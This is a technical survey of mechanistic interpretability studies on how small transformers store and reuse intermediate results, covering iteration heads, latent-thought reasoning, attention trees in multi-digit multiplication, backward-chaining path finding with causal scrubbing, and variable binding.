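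The two tokens would be identical in both prompts, so any difference between their vectors must come from the earlier pairs, through attention inside the a-block. If swapping these vectors turned 51 into 22, the model would have gathered information about $a$ in the a-block and read it from there later. Wessel, in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Compositional Circuit*, reports a comparable result in large language models, where some patches worked even between prompts with no tokens in common. If the swap had no effect, the model might still keep $a$ at other positions in the a-block. The researcher would need to repeat the test with the uninformative pair in other places before concluding that the model infers $a$ anew at the query.

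## Steps written out as tokens or held in latent thoughts

In the double exponential, the value the model had to carry over never appeared in the prompt, so it was hard to tell whether the model had computed it early or late. This is much easier to tell when the model writes every intermediate result as a token.

### Five functions in a one-layer model

Ramesh, Lubana and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Capabilities of Autoregressive Transformers*, built a task of this kind. Each prompt starts with five tokens that name functions, followed by six data tokens drawn from ten symbols. Each function is a fixed one-to-one mapping from symbols to symbols, which the model learns during training. In the step-by-step format, the model writes all six symbols after applying each function in turn. In the direct format, it writes only the six symbols that result from the fifth function.

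The researchers found a 12-layer model's attention maps hard to read, so they looked at a one-layer model trained on the step-by-step format. They kept the five function tokens fixed and averaged the attention map over 1,000 data inputs. Each row put its weight on two tokens, the function to apply next and the symbol to apply it to.

The map divides into five blocks, one per step, because of how the sequence is laid out. If the sequence contains only the tokens described so far, the functions are at positions 1 to 5, the data at 6 to 11, and the five results at 12 to 41. The model predicts each token from the position before it, so it computes the first symbol of the first result at position 11. There the head has to read the function at position 1 and the symbol at position 6. At position 12 it reads positions 1 and 7. The head switches to the next function every six rows.

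The symbol it reads, by contrast, is always five positions back, which alone would give one unbroken diagonal stripe. The visible boundaries in the map therefore come from the function tokens, and the stripe shows the reuse of earlier results.

This averaged map is better evidence of reuse than the one for the double exponential. With only one layer, the head reads just the tokens and their positions. Averaging also loses little information, because the head's attention depends on position, not on the data. Attention weights can't be negative, so an average near zero means that the weight was near zero for almost every input. So unless the value vectors for the original data are very large, the model gets almost nothing from that data after the first step and has to use the result it has just written. Ramesh and colleagues call their attention results preliminary. An obvious way to check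 them would be to alter one written symbol and see whether the next result changes to match.

The direct format, which has no written steps, was much harder to learn. With written steps, a 12-layer model trained on about 100 combinations of functions could handle nearly all 3,125. Without them, a model trained on 2,000 combinations still failed on new ones. Even with only two functions to compose, a model trained on 500 of the 625 combinations didn't generalize to the other 125.

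Ramesh and colleagues attribute this to the order of the layers. In one forward pass, G(F(x)) needs F in an earlier layer than G, and F(G(x)) needs the opposite, so the network has to learn copies of each function in several layers. When the steps are written out, one copy of each function is enough. They proved that a network with one layer per function can solve a simplified version of the direct task, so the failures show only that training didn't find such a solution.

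They found an exception when one function replaced symbols and the other rearranged them. In that case, 250 of 625 combinations were enough for the direct format. They speculate that this works because the two functions change different properties of the input.

### The iteration head

In that task, the right place to look was always the same distance back. Cabannes, Arnal and colleagues (2024), in *Iteration Head*, studied inputs of varying length, where the model has to work out where to look. Their tasks update a state $s$ with one input at a time:

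$$s_t = F(s_{t-1}, x_t) .$$

In the parity task, inputs are 0 or 1, the state starts at 0, and $F$ adds the input to the state modulo 2. The sequence lists all the inputs, then an end-of-input marker, then the states one by one.

Suppose the inputs are 1, 0, 1, 1 at positions 1 to 4, with the marker at position 5. The model has written the states 1 and 1 at positions 6 and 7, and must now compute the third state. A two-layer model with one head per layer can do so as follows:

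1. The head in layer 1 attends from position 7 to the marker and copies the marker's position, 5.
2. The MLP in layer 1 subtracts, getting 7 − 5 + 1 = 3. The next input is therefore the third.
3. The head in layer 2 attends to position 3 and copies the input there, which is 1.
4. The MLP in layer 2 adds this input to the previous state and gets 1 + 1 = 0 modulo 2.

In the circuit that Cabannes and colleagues describe, the model reuses its result by writing it out and taking it in again as its latest token. The previous state is the token at position 7, where the computation is taking place, so it is already in the residual stream and attention supplies only the new input. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of multi-step reasoning, wrongly describes iteration heads as attending to earlier generated tokens to carry interim results forward, giving the example of a head that reads "Step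 4" to produce "Step 5".

The trained models' attention maps matched this circuit. In layer 1, every position after the marker attended to the marker, which appears as a vertical line on the map. In layer 2, attention followed a diagonal through the inputs. The maps barely varied between inputs of the same length, so averaging them would lose almost nothing. A block score would lose a lot, because it would show that the states attend to the inputs in layer 2 but not that each state attends to exactly one input.

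Cabannes and colleagues also intervened on the attention weights. Accuracy stayed perfect when they kept only the links in the circuit and set all others to zero, but it fell to nearly random when they removed either the attention to the marker or the attention to the current input.

The circuit did not always appear. The researchers measured how often it did by counting how many of the expected links had a weight above 0.5. The layer 1 pattern formed in almost every model, except when all the training sequences were very short. The layer 2 pattern was less reliable, especially in models with small vectors, for which position subtraction seems difficult. Some of these models attended only to every second input, but could still recover the inputs in between if layer 1 had copied each input to the next position.

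Attention in this circuit doesn't depend on $F$, so a model should be able to reuse it when the task changes. Cabannes and colleagues trained a model to copy its input, then retrained only the layer 2 MLP on parity. The model reached 100% accuracy in under 20 epochs (passes through the training data). They also trained models for 200 epochs on a polynomial task, $s_t = s_{t-1}x_t + 1$ modulo 11, then switched them to parity. These models learned parity in fewer than 30 more epochs, while models trained only on parity took about 1,000.

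They suspect that parity is slow to learn because a network can solve it in many ways, such as adding up all the inputs at once, and these solutions compete during training. The polynomial task has fewer alternatives because the order of its inputs matters. The network reuses a mechanism for finding inputs from one task in the other, but no intermediate values pass between them.

### Vectors in place of written steps

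Some newer models reason in "latent thoughts", which avoid the information loss of writing a result as a token. *The Weight of Silence* (2026) describes one such method, Coconut, in which the model feeds its final vector back in as the next input instead of choosing a token. This vector could in principle represent several possible next steps at once. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (2026) points out that, like a written token, it also carries signals from deep layers back to shallow ones.

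Liang and Pan studied a small model, with three layers and two attention heads in each, that uses a related method called CODI. The same network learns two tasks. As a "teacher" it writes out every intermediate state, and as a "student" it passes through six latent thoughts and prints only the answer. Training pushes the student's internal vectors just before the answer to match the teacher's. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) applies both Coconut and CODI to language models with up to 4 billion parameters.

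Their task has the same form as the polynomial task above, but modulo 50. With three inputs there are two steps:

$$s_2 = x_1x_2 + 1 \bmod 50, \qquad s_3 = s_2x_3 + 1 \bmod 50 .$$

For the inputs 4, 7 and 3, the intermediate value $s_2$ is 29 and the answer is 38. The model computes $s_2$ by the time it starts its latent thoughts, where probes can read $s_2$ but not the last input, $x_3$. Instead, $x_3$ goes directly to the position where the model produces its answer, and several heads there attend strongly to $x_3$.

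Patching supports this division. When the researchers corrupted $x_3$, restoring the original vectors at the latent thoughts recovered none of the answers. Restoring the vector at the answer position after layer 2 recovered all of them, but this is less informative because most of the computation is over by then. So the thoughts hold the result of the first step, and the model carries out the second step only at the answer position.

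Liang and Pan also ran two experiments to test how $s_2$ reaches the answer. In the first, they stopped the answer position from attending to the thoughts and to the markers on either side of them. Accuracy fell from 100% to 3.8%, close to the 2% expected from guessing. They then reopened one position at a time. In the second experiment, they took two prompts with the same $x_3$ but different values of $s_2$, and copied the vectors at one position from one run into the other. The table shows how often the answer changed to the other prompt's answer.

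| Position | Accuracy with only this position reopened | Answers that switched after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Start marker | 4.9% | 90.1% |
| Thought 1 | 87% | 80.1% |
| Thought 2 | 97% | 71.5% |
| Thought 3 | 94% | – |
| Thought 4 | 80% | – |
| Thought 5 | 47% | 0.5% |
| Thought 6 | 28% | 0% |

The swap is close to the test needed to show reuse, because it changes the answer to the one the new intermediate value implies. The swapped vectors might still carry $x_1$ and $x_2$ separately instead of $s_2$, but the first experiment makes this unlikely. With the thoughts blocked, the model almost never got the answer right, even though the answer position could still attend to $x_1$ and $x_2$ directly.

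The two columns seem inconsistent. A swap at the start marker has the largest effect, even though the answer position gets almost nothing useful from that marker alone. Thought 5 can supply the value about half the time, but swapping it has almost no effect. Liang and Pan conclude that the later thoughts are no longer the main route. Redundancy probably explains part of the inconsistency. Each thought feeds into the next, so a swap at the start changes every later copy of $s_2$. A swap at thought 5 leaves the first four thoughts unchanged, and the answer position can still read the old value from them.

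### Longer chains

On three-step problems, most of the trained models formed both intermediate values, although some formed only the last. On problems with four or more steps, probes usually found only the last intermediate value, or sometimes the last two. The final input still took the direct route. This pattern held even for chains of 31 steps, and varying the number of latent thoughts from 1 to 20 didn't reliably produce a longer sequence of intermediate values.

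The arithmetic makes this shortcut possible. Multiplying by 10 modulo 50 gives only five possible results, so most of the information about the previous state is lost. Some information is lost whenever the input shares a factor with 50, as 29 of the 49 possible inputs do. The chance that none of the last five inputs shares a factor with 50 is only about 1%, so a model can often find the answer while knowing little about the early steps. Modulo a prime such as 41, no input causes any loss of information, so the answer depends on the whole history.

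Liang and Pan compared three kinds of training on sequences of up to 32 inputs. The accuracies are averages over all lengths:

| Modulus | Written steps | Latent thoughts | Answer only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41 (prime) | 100% | 8.7% | 5.4% |
| 43 (prime) | 28.7% | 8.6% | 5.3% |
| 48 | 100% | 91.1% | 45.6% |
| 49 | 100% | 20.0% | 8.5% |
| 50 | 100% | 44.0% | 25.8% |

The result for 49 fits the explanation well. Although 49 isn't prime, only 6 of its 48 possible inputs erase anything, and the latent model does almost as badly as with a prime. The low score for written steps at 43 doesn't fit, and may just reflect a failed training run. Liang and Pan found the same contrast in a task with no arithmetic, where each step applied a function from a fixed table. On long chains, the last intermediate value was readable when some of the functions merged states, but not when all of them were one-to-one.

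The latent thoughts also depend on the written steps used in training. The late intermediate values disappeared from the thoughts when the researchers removed both the teacher's task and the vector matching, but remained when they removed only the matching.

A transformer trained only on final answers can also form intermediate states. In a three-layer model, each state became readable at the position of the next input, but a five-layer model showed almost no trace of these states. Gradually removing the written steps during training can produce a model that multiplies without them.

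### Learning which result to reuse

In all these tasks, each step uses the result immediately before it. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (Kong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) varies which earlier results a step uses. Its string-editing problems combine 24 functions with ten "routing mechanisms", rules that determine which earlier outputs the next function receives. For example, the third step might receive only the first output, or the first two joined together. The prompt shows the full nested expression but doesn't define the functions.

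An 8-billion-parameter Llama model first learned to imitate correct worked solutions, then went through reinforcement learning that rewarded only a correct final string. In one experiment, the reinforcement learning stage left out every problem that used a particular routing mechanism, and the model did worse on new problems that needed it. Adding back shorter problems with that mechanism restored most of the lost accuracy, and the shortest ones helped most.

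The prompt spells out which outputs go where, so the model's trouble was in using this information. Training on single functions also helped much less than training on combinations. Starting from the same imitation-trained model, reinforcement learning on single functions raised accuracy on new four-step problems from 4.8% to 14.8%, while training on three-step problems raised it to 42.6%.

These results suggest that a model can learn the operations and still need training in choosing which results to pass between them. They measure only accuracy, so they don't show whether attention fails. The model might attend to the wrong earlier string, or attend to the right one and then apply the function incorrectly. Blocking attention to the correct string would help distinguish these cases. The model's answers should change if it had been attending to that string, and mostly stay the same if it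 had been attending to the wrong one.

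## Multiplication and path finding: partial results stored at earlier positions

In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) studied a small transformer that multiplies two four-digit numbers. Training gradually removed its written steps, and it still gets the right answers when it prints only the answer. They conclude that the model computes products of digits at early positions, stores them there, and retrieves them when it has to produce a digit of the answer.

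### Training the written steps away

The model has two layers with four heads each. Bai and colleagues first trained it on problems with the long multiplication written out, showing the first number times each digit of the second, with running totals. After each pass through the training data, they deleted eight more tokens from the start of the working, until only the problem and the answer remained. The final model got 100% of the test problems right.

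A second model of the same size, trained only on problems and answers (which the paper calls standard fine-tuning), got fewer than 1% of problems right, and a 12-layer version did no better. The second model still predicted about 81% of digits correctly. It learned the two lowest digits and the highest one quickly, and the third-lowest later, but it never learned the four in between.

The middle digits are hard because so much goes into them. Let $a_0$ be the units digit of the first number, $a_1$ its tens digit and so on, with $b_0, b_1, \dots$ for the second number and $c_0, c_1, \dots$ for the answer. Then

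$$s_k = \sum_{i+j=k} a_i b_j, \qquad \hat{c}_k = s_k + r_{k-1}, \qquad c_k = \hat{c}_k \bmod 10, \qquad r_k = \lfloor \hat{c}_k / 10 \rfloor .$$

Here $s_k$ is the digit sum of a column, $r_k$ is the carry out of it (with $r_{-1} = 0$), and $\hat{c}_k$ is the running value, which determines both the printed digit and the next carry. For 1234 × 5678 = 7,006,652, the first three columns from the right are:

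| Answer digit | Products | Digit sum | Carry in | Running value | Digit printed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $c_0$ | 4×8 | 32 | 0 | 32 | 2 |
| $c_1$ | 3×8 + 4×7 | 52 | 3 | 55 | 5 |
| $c_2$ | 2×8 + 3×7 + 4×6 | 61 | 5 | 66 | 6 |

The third digit therefore depends on six products, three in its own column (16 + 21 + 24) and three more through the carry.

### The attention tree for the third digit

The model reads both numbers and prints the answer with the lowest digit first. When the third digit is due, it has already printed 2 and 5, and it computes the 6 at the position of the 5. Bai and colleagues found that two heads in layer 2 read a small set of earlier positions at this point. They then looked at what the layer 1 heads had read at those positions:

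| Position that layer 2 reads | Pairs of digits that layer 1 read there | Products |
|---|---|---|
| $b_0$ (the 8 in 5678) | $a_2, b_0$ | 2×8 = 16 |
| $b_2$ (the 6 in 5678) | $a_1, b_1$ and $a_0, b_2$ | 3×7 = 21 and 4×6 = 24 |
| $c_0$ (the printed 2) | $a_1, b_0$ and $a_0, b_1$ | 3×8 = 24 and 4×7 = 28 |

The first two rows supply the digit sum, 61, and the last row supplies the 52 that produces the carry. The same two heads also read three other positions. The computation can be drawn as a tree with the answer digit at the root and pairs of digits at the leaves. The other answer digits have similar trees.

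The table omits one product, $a_0 b_0$. Bai and colleagues could not say exactly how the model gets it, but suggest it may reuse the two digits from other places or attend weakly to $a_0$. Omitting this product (4×8) makes no difference in this example, because 52 and 55 both carry a 5.

The written working in the training data went row by row, starting with 1234 × 8, whereas the tree gathers products by column. So the model does not seem to have simply kept the written steps in hidden form. *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (2026) proves that training an idealised model can produce attention of this shape, in which a step in a tree of computations places almost exactly half its attention on each of the two results it combines.

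The number of layers limits what the model can reuse here. The model computes the running value 55 in layer 2 at the position of the printed 2, so layer 2 at the next position can't read it. The model can fetch the old products but must add them up again for every new digit. It can read only one part of the 55 directly, the 5 it printed.

### How far the maps can be trusted

The attention maps are averages over 1,000 test problems. Averaging should hide little here, because the positions the model needs to attend to depend only on which answer digit it is about to produce. But when an average map shows half the weight on each of two digits, the head could be attending to both digits in every problem, or to one digit in some problems and the other digit in the rest.

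Plots of individual head outputs make this unlikely, at least for the heads shown. If a head puts a share $\alpha$ of its attention on $a_i$ and the rest on $b_j$, its output is approximately $\alpha A_i + (1-\alpha) B_j$, where $A_i$ and $B_j$ are the vectors the head moves for the two digits. The plotted outputs form one cluster for each value of one digit, and each cluster contains smaller clusters for the values of the other digit, arranged in the same shape. A head that read only one digit at a time would not produce this nested pattern.

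The formula also shows that the head delivers a weighted sum of two digits, not their product. The model needs an MLP to turn 3 and 7 into 21. The earlier position holds a partial result only if the MLP in layer 1 does this multiplication. Otherwise, it holds just a pair of digits that the model has yet to multiply.

Probes give slight evidence that layer 1 computes the products. Bai and colleagues trained linear regressions to predict the running value at each answer position from the vector between layer 2's attention and its MLP. The errors were much smaller for the successful model than for the failed one. Attention in layer 2 only takes weighted averages of layer 1's outputs, so if a sum of products is readable at this point, layer 1 has probably done the multiplying. The error must be small for this inference to hold, because a linear function of two random digits already explains 83%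 of the variance in their product. Bai and colleagues did not probe for the individual products at the positions where the model is supposed to store them.

In the digit-swap test, the researchers replaced one digit of the problem at random and measured how much the model's score for each answer digit changed. They used 1,000 samples for each combination of problem digit and answer digit. The successful model showed all the expected dependencies, as any model that always multiplies correctly must, however it computes the answer. The failed model's result is more informative, because its middle answer digits did not respond properly to the earlier digits they depend on.

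Bai and colleagues concluded that standard training gets stuck before it finds these long-range dependencies, and they tested this by repairing it. They attached a linear readout to two of the heads in layer 2 and added a penalty, called an auxiliary loss, whenever the readouts mispredicted the running value:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}} + \lambda \cdot \frac{1}{2}\sum_{h} \frac{1}{8}\sum_{k=0}^{7} (z_k^h - \hat{c}_k)^2$$

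where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}}$ is the ordinary loss for predicting tokens, $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty and $z_k^h$ is the prediction from head $h$. With this addition, a two-layer model reached 99% accuracy without ever seeing written steps.

This is good evidence that forming the running value is enough to overcome the obstacle. It is weaker evidence about the first model, because here the researchers chose the intermediate value themselves. The repaired model's attention pattern also differs somewhat, forming a similar tree but with one layer 2 head that reads all the necessary digits at once. Wei (2026) disputes the diagnosis in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, arguing that the long distances come from writing the numbers in a line and using a transformer, since each step of long multiplication involves only neighbouring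 cells on a two-dimensional grid.

### Nobody has cut the tree

Bai and colleagues don't report knocking out the links to the storage positions or patching the vectors there, so the tree is a plausible account of how the model works but hasn't been directly tested. The position that computes the answer digit can also read pairs of digits through its own layer 1 heads, and we don't know how much it depends on the copies stored elsewhere.

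A patch could settle this for a single product. In 1234 × 5678, the position of the 6 should hold 3×7 and 4×6 after layer 1. Suppose we replace its vector with the one from 1254 × 5678, which should hold 5×7 and 4×6. If layer 2 fetches the product from there, the running value rises from 66 to 80 and the third digit changes from 6 to 0. The correct third digit of 1254 × 5678 is 2, because the carry changes as well, so a 0 would mean that the model took the changed product from the patched position and everything else from the original problem.

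Satariyan, Cousin and Biau (2026), in *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*, ran a test of this kind on a different multiplication model. Their six-layer model is given no written steps and prints the highest digit first, so the digits it has already printed can't help it with a carry. They also put a space between adjacent digits. The best of three models trained with spaces got 89% of problems right, while a model trained without them got 1%. They tentatively suggest that each space gives the model a position used only to predict the next digit.

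They paired problems that had the same digit sum in one column but different carries into it, 10 in one and 5 in the other. They then copied the vector at one position from the second problem into the first and counted how often the answer digit changed to the one that a carry of 5 implies. For the fourth digit from the right, copying the vector at the space just before it changed the digit as predicted in 46% of cases after the third layer, 67% after the fourth and 84% after the fifth. By then, copying the vector at any other position had almost no effect.

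For the fifth digit from the right, copying the vector at that digit's own space had no effect until after the fifth layer, and even then it changed the digit as predicted in only 15% of cases. After the third and fourth layers, copying the vector at the space before the sixth digit changed the fifth digit as predicted in 36% to 39% of cases. The model prints the sixth digit before the fifth, and both depend on the same carry. So the model appears to compute the carry at an earlier position and pass it on to a later one.

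Satariyan and colleagues found that changing the stored value changes the answer to match, which Bai and colleagues did not test. However, the pairs shared a digit sum, so the copied vector might hold the whole running value instead of the carry. Satariyan and colleagues also did not identify the attention heads that pass it on. Their result makes storage at earlier positions more plausible in general, but it concerns carries in another network, not the products in Bai and colleagues' tree.

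### Removing one head at a time

Researchers can also intervene on attention heads instead of positions, as Qiu, Li and colleagues (2026) did in *Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies*. Their model has one layer and three heads, and it multiplies a five-digit number by a single digit. In 57257 × 2, the tens digit requires 5×2 = 10 plus the 1 carried from 7×2 = 14. The total is 11, so the model has to output 1 and carry 1.

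Qiu and colleagues split this work into subtasks: multiplying two digits, finding the carry from the previous column, and using one carry while passing on another. The attention maps show each head moving along the five-digit number one digit at a time, with the heads reading neighbouring digits. This suggests a division of labour. To test it, the researchers replaced each head's output with its average over the dataset and measured the loss on examples related to each subtask:

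| Head removed | Multiplying two digits | Finding the carry | Using a carry and passing one on |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.000 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| Head 0 | 0.315 | **7.846** | 0.784 |
| Head 1 | 0.632 | 0.979 | **6.161** |
| Head 2 | **5.552** | 1.258 | 1.116 |

The head whose removal does the most damage differs from column to column, so no single head is simply more important than the others. The maps alone could not have shown this. *Dissecting Multiplication in Transformers* (2024), an earlier study by some of the same researchers, described a similar ablation in words but gave no such figures.

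However, the heads are less separate than Qiu and colleagues suggest. They call all the smaller effects minor, but a loss of 1.258 means the model typically gives the correct digit a probability of only 28%. Guessing evenly among ten digits gives a loss of 2.3, so the large values mean that the damaged model is confidently wrong, possibly in part because its MLP receives unfamiliar input.

The table is also evidence that the heads divide the work, not that they reuse earlier results. The model has only one layer, so its three heads run at the same time and none can use another's output. The only earlier results the model can retrieve are the answer digits it has already printed. These do seem to help, since accuracy was 99.8% when the model printed the lowest digit first and 89.8% when it printed the highest digit first.

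### Climbing a tree from the goal

The idea that transformers use some positions as storage predates the multiplication studies. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task*, Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024) trained a six-layer model with one head per layer to find paths in trees with 16 nodes. The prompt lists the edges of the tree, each as a parent followed by a child, then names a goal and the root. The model prints the path from the root to the goal. It got the whole path right for 99.7% of 15,000 new trees.

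In one of their examples the root is 9, the goal is 11 and the path is

$$9 \to 1 \to 5 \to 13 \to 15 \to 0 \to 6 \to 12 \to 10 \to 11 .$$

Node 9 has two children, 1 and 7, and the model must choose between them before it has printed anything. It works backwards from the goal:

1. In layer 1, the head copies each parent to the position of its child, so the position of 11 also carries "parent 10". It also copies the goal, 11, to the last position in the prompt.
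2. In layer 2, the head at the last position looks for the child 11 and copies its parent, 10.
3. In layer 3, the head looks for the child 10 and copies its parent, 12. Layers 4, 5 and 6 can continue in the same way to 6, 0 and 15.

Brinkmann and colleagues call the heads in the later layers deduction heads. They resemble induction heads but fetch the item before a match instead of the item after it. Probe results support the first step. A probe's score for recovering an edge from the child's position rose from 0.11 before layer 1 to 1.00 (a perfect score) after it.

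The edges are stored at earlier positions, while the chain of ancestors builds up at the last position, where each layer can use what the previous layer added. With six layers, the model can climb at most five levels this way. In the example, it gets only as far as 15, which isn't enough to determine whether to start with 1 or 7.

### Causal scrubbing

Brinkmann and colleagues tested this account with a method from Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022). The researcher states a hypothesis about exactly what a part of the network represents, then replaces that part's output with its output on a different input that has the same represented value under the hypothesis. If the hypothesis is right, the swap should not change performance.

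The hypothesis is that the head in layer 3 supplies the node two levels above the goal, and nothing else that matters. To test this, we can take two trees that differ in many ways but both have node 12 two levels above the goal, and run the model on one tree with the head's output from the other. If performance drops, the head was supplying something that the hypothesis left out. Unlike most activation patching, this method, called causal scrubbing, keeps the represented value fixed and tests whether the answer stays the same.

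The share of performance that survives is

$$L_{CS} = \frac{L_{\text{scrubbed}} - L_{\text{random}}}{L_{\text{model}} - L_{\text{random}}}$$

where the terms on the right are the losses of the model after the swaps, of a model that guesses evenly, and of the intact model. A score of 1 means that the swaps did no harm. Redwood Research prefers swaps to zeros or averages because a swapped output is one the component really produces, so the test is less likely to push the network into unfamiliar territory.

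Causal scrubbing can be a strict test. When Redwood Research applied it to a simple account of induction heads in a two-layer model, the model kept only 35% of its performance, and the researchers had to add several more information paths to the account to raise this to 86%. But a false hypothesis can also pass. If two features always occur together in the data, scrubbing can't show which one a component represents, and a hypothesis that ignores parts of the network that hurt performance can score too well.

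For paths of up to five steps, the backward-chaining account recovered close to 100% of the model's performance. On longer paths, it still described the heads in the first four layers well, but not those in the last two. After swaps in those two layers, the model made confident wrong predictions, so their heads must do something other than climb one more level.

### Spare tokens and a shortcut

They also collect partial paths from other positions. Some tokens in the prompt, such as commas, carry no information the task needs. Brinkmann and colleagues found that the model uses these "register tokens" as working memory. At each one, the model takes a node as a subgoal and works upward from it, in parallel with the main chain.

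In the example, the last position has climbed to 6 by layer 4. If one spare token had started at 6 and climbed to 13, and another had started at 13 and climbed to 1, the last two layers could join the pieces and find that 1 leads to 11. The spare tokens come before the goal in the prompt, so the causal mask prevents them from attending to it. Their subgoals therefore can't depend on the goal, and the results they store may turn out to be useless.

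A probe recovered the partial paths from the spare tokens after layer 4 with a score of 0.93. The researchers used the attention maps, where nearly all the weight fell on one position at a time, to work out which path to look for. The probe's result is therefore also evidence that the maps were a fair guide to what these tokens contained.

They then replaced the vectors at the spare tokens with vectors from other trees. This made no difference when the goal was up to four steps away and very little at five, but it had a clear effect beyond that. This pattern supports the account well, because the main chain runs out of layers at that distance. However, they measured how far the preference for the correct node fell, which shows that the model depends on the stored paths but not that a different stored path would lead it to the corresponding wrong turn. The analysis also covers only prompts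 that list the edges from the leaves up to the root.

The last two layers also raise the scores of the current node's children that have children of their own. This shortcut helps on long paths, because a node with no children can't lead to a goal further down. When Brinkmann and colleagues exempted the contributions of the spare tokens and child positions from swapping in these two layers, most of the performance returned for paths of all lengths. This test is more lenient than the original, since scrubbing can't detect errors in the parts it leaves alone.

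In the shortcut, the two heads attend to the child in every edge except those that start at the current node. Each edge they read lowers its child's score and raises its parent's. The scores of the current node's children aren't lowered, because the heads skip them. Low attention weights therefore mark the candidates, although someone looking for the most important positions on the attention map would probably pick those with high weights.

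*Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (2024) reports something similar in models trained on more general graphs. In some layers, a token attended strongly to every other token except one, and the low weight transferred information from that token. To detect such cases, the researchers changed individual attention weights both to zero and to a high value. They kept the links where either change affected the prediction or a later important link.

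From these links they reconstructed the computation separately for each of 2,000 inputs instead of averaging across them. In most cases the position of each node seemed to store the set of nodes reachable from it, and each layer merged stored sets, which could extend the search to up to twice the distance. The same analysis did not find this algorithm in an untrained model. These models had no causal mask, so each position could attend to both earlier and later ones. The model in *Spectral Journey* (2025) instead finds shortest paths by comparing distances between the vectors for edges, without moving through the graph layer by layer.

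## Sudoku, variable lookup and function remapping: what heads write as well as where they look

In the path-finding model, attending to an edge lowered the score of the edge's child node, so the nodes with the least attention were the best candidates. An attention map couldn't have revealed this, because it shows where a head reads but not how it uses what it reads.

### Two circuits in one head

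Elhage and colleagues make the distinction exact by multiplying a head's four weight matrices together in pairs:

$$W_{QK} = W_Q^\top W_K, \qquad W_{OV} = W_O W_V .$$

Before scaling, the score for position $i$ reading position $j$ is $x_i^\top W_{QK}\, x_j$, and the head adds $\sum_j A_{ij} W_{OV}\, x_j$ to the residual stream at position $i$. The query-key (QK) circuit, $W_{QK}$, determines where the head reads, and the output-value (OV) circuit, $W_{OV}$, determines what it writes. The attention map $A$ depends only on the QK circuit.

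They suggest a thought experiment in which we run a model without MLPs once, save its attention maps, and run it again with those maps held fixed. The output of the second run is a linear function of the input tokens.

To see what a head writes, we can pass a token's embedding through $W_{OV}$ and then through the matrix that turns the final vector into a score, or logit, for each possible next token. Doing this for every token gives a table of how reading each token changes the score of every token, including itself. In a one-layer model, Elhage and colleagues found that 10 of 12 heads mostly copied, so that reading a token raised that token's own score.

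Some heads suppress the token they read instead of copying it, though people who read attention maps tend to assume that every head copies. *Copy Suppression* (2023) describes a head in GPT-2 Small, an early language model, that lowers the score of the token it reads. For 84.7% of the vocabulary, the token itself was among the ten whose scores fell most. An attention map doesn't show whether a head copies or suppresses. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020) proposes measuring the length of the weighted vector that a head moves, but a length has no sign, so it doesn't show this either.

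In a network with several layers, an earlier head can change where a later head reads by changing the later head's queries or keys, and what it moves by changing its values.

### Fetching a number, then adding it

Exoo, Bietti and Sous (2026), in *Assign and Add*, trained a small model on prompts such as "c 1, b 17, a 42, + b 19 =", where the answer is 17 + 19 = 36. Sums are modulo 59, and the operands can be numbers, variables or one of each. The model has two layers with one head each, and only the second layer has an MLP. It solves the example as follows:

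1. In layer 1, each assigned number attends to the variable just before it, so the position of 17 also carries "b". The equals sign attends to the two operands and copies "b" and "19".
2. In layer 2, the head at the equals sign matches its "b" with the "b" at the position of 17, and reads the 17. It also reads the 19.
3. The MLP in layer 2 receives both numbers and computes 36.

The first two steps work like an ordinary induction head, except that this head passes the 17 to an MLP instead of predicting it as the next token.

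Let $v(n)$ be the vector that the OV circuit in layer 2 produces for the number $n$. If the account is right, the MLP should receive something close to $v(17) + v(19)$ whether the prompt contains 17 + 19 or b + 19 with b = 17. Exoo and colleagues compared the actual vector with this sum using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction. The similarity was very close to 1, and much lower when they shuffled the operands at random. They also found that two prompts with the same underlying sum, such as 3 + 4 and b + 4 with b = 3, gave very similar vectors, while prompts with different sums did not. The comparisons with shuffled operands and different sums are needed because vectors from the same position of the same network can be similar for unrelated reasons, such as all containing the embedding of the equals sign.

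Linear probes could predict the answer from the vector after the MLP but not from the vector before it. The success is almost guaranteed, since the network computes its answer from that later vector with a linear map. The failure is more informative because it suggests that attention supplies the operands and the MLP adds them.

In a more convincing test, Exoo and colleagues ran the MLP on its own, with no prompt or attention, and gave it $v(a) + v(b)$ for all 3,481 pairs of numbers. It got 99.94% of them right, all but about two. So the MLP can add almost any two numbers that attention delivers, and the similarity tests show that attention delivers them in the same form with or without variables.

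This explains why the model generalizes well. Training left out about 30% of the possible sums in every form, so if 1 + 3 was missing, c + 3 with c = 1 was missing too. It also kept certain variables out of one of the two operand positions. The model still got 99.4% of the missing sums right, and 99.6% of the sums with variables in new positions. Since $v(14) + v(17)$ is the same in either order, only the attention has to adapt when a variable changes position, and the MLP doesn't need to learn anything new.

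The model uses the same weights to do the addition at the equals sign every time, but it doesn't reuse an earlier result, because the 17 is given in the prompt. The multiplication model, by contrast, seems to store partial products at one position and fetch them from another.

The order in which the model learned helps explain why it didn't build a second adder for variables. It learned to add plain numbers in about the first 5,000 steps. Between steps 5,300 and 5,400, accuracy on variables jumped as the equals sign began to attend to variable operands and the matching in layer 2 sharpened. Exoo and colleagues also analysed a simplified version mathematically and found that once the adder works, training on one-variable problems mainly pushes the layer 2 head towards matching variable names. This is an easy improvement for training to find, because it sends the right number to an adder that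 already exists. Their detailed analysis covers a single training run, though a second run showed similar jumps at different times.

### Following a chain of variables

Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, swapped a fetched value inside a running model to see whether the answer changed to match, a test Exoo and colleagues did not run. The 12-layer model follows chains of assignments. A program might contain b = 8, q = b and z = q among many irrelevant lines, and the model must give the value of z, which requires lookup but no arithmetic.

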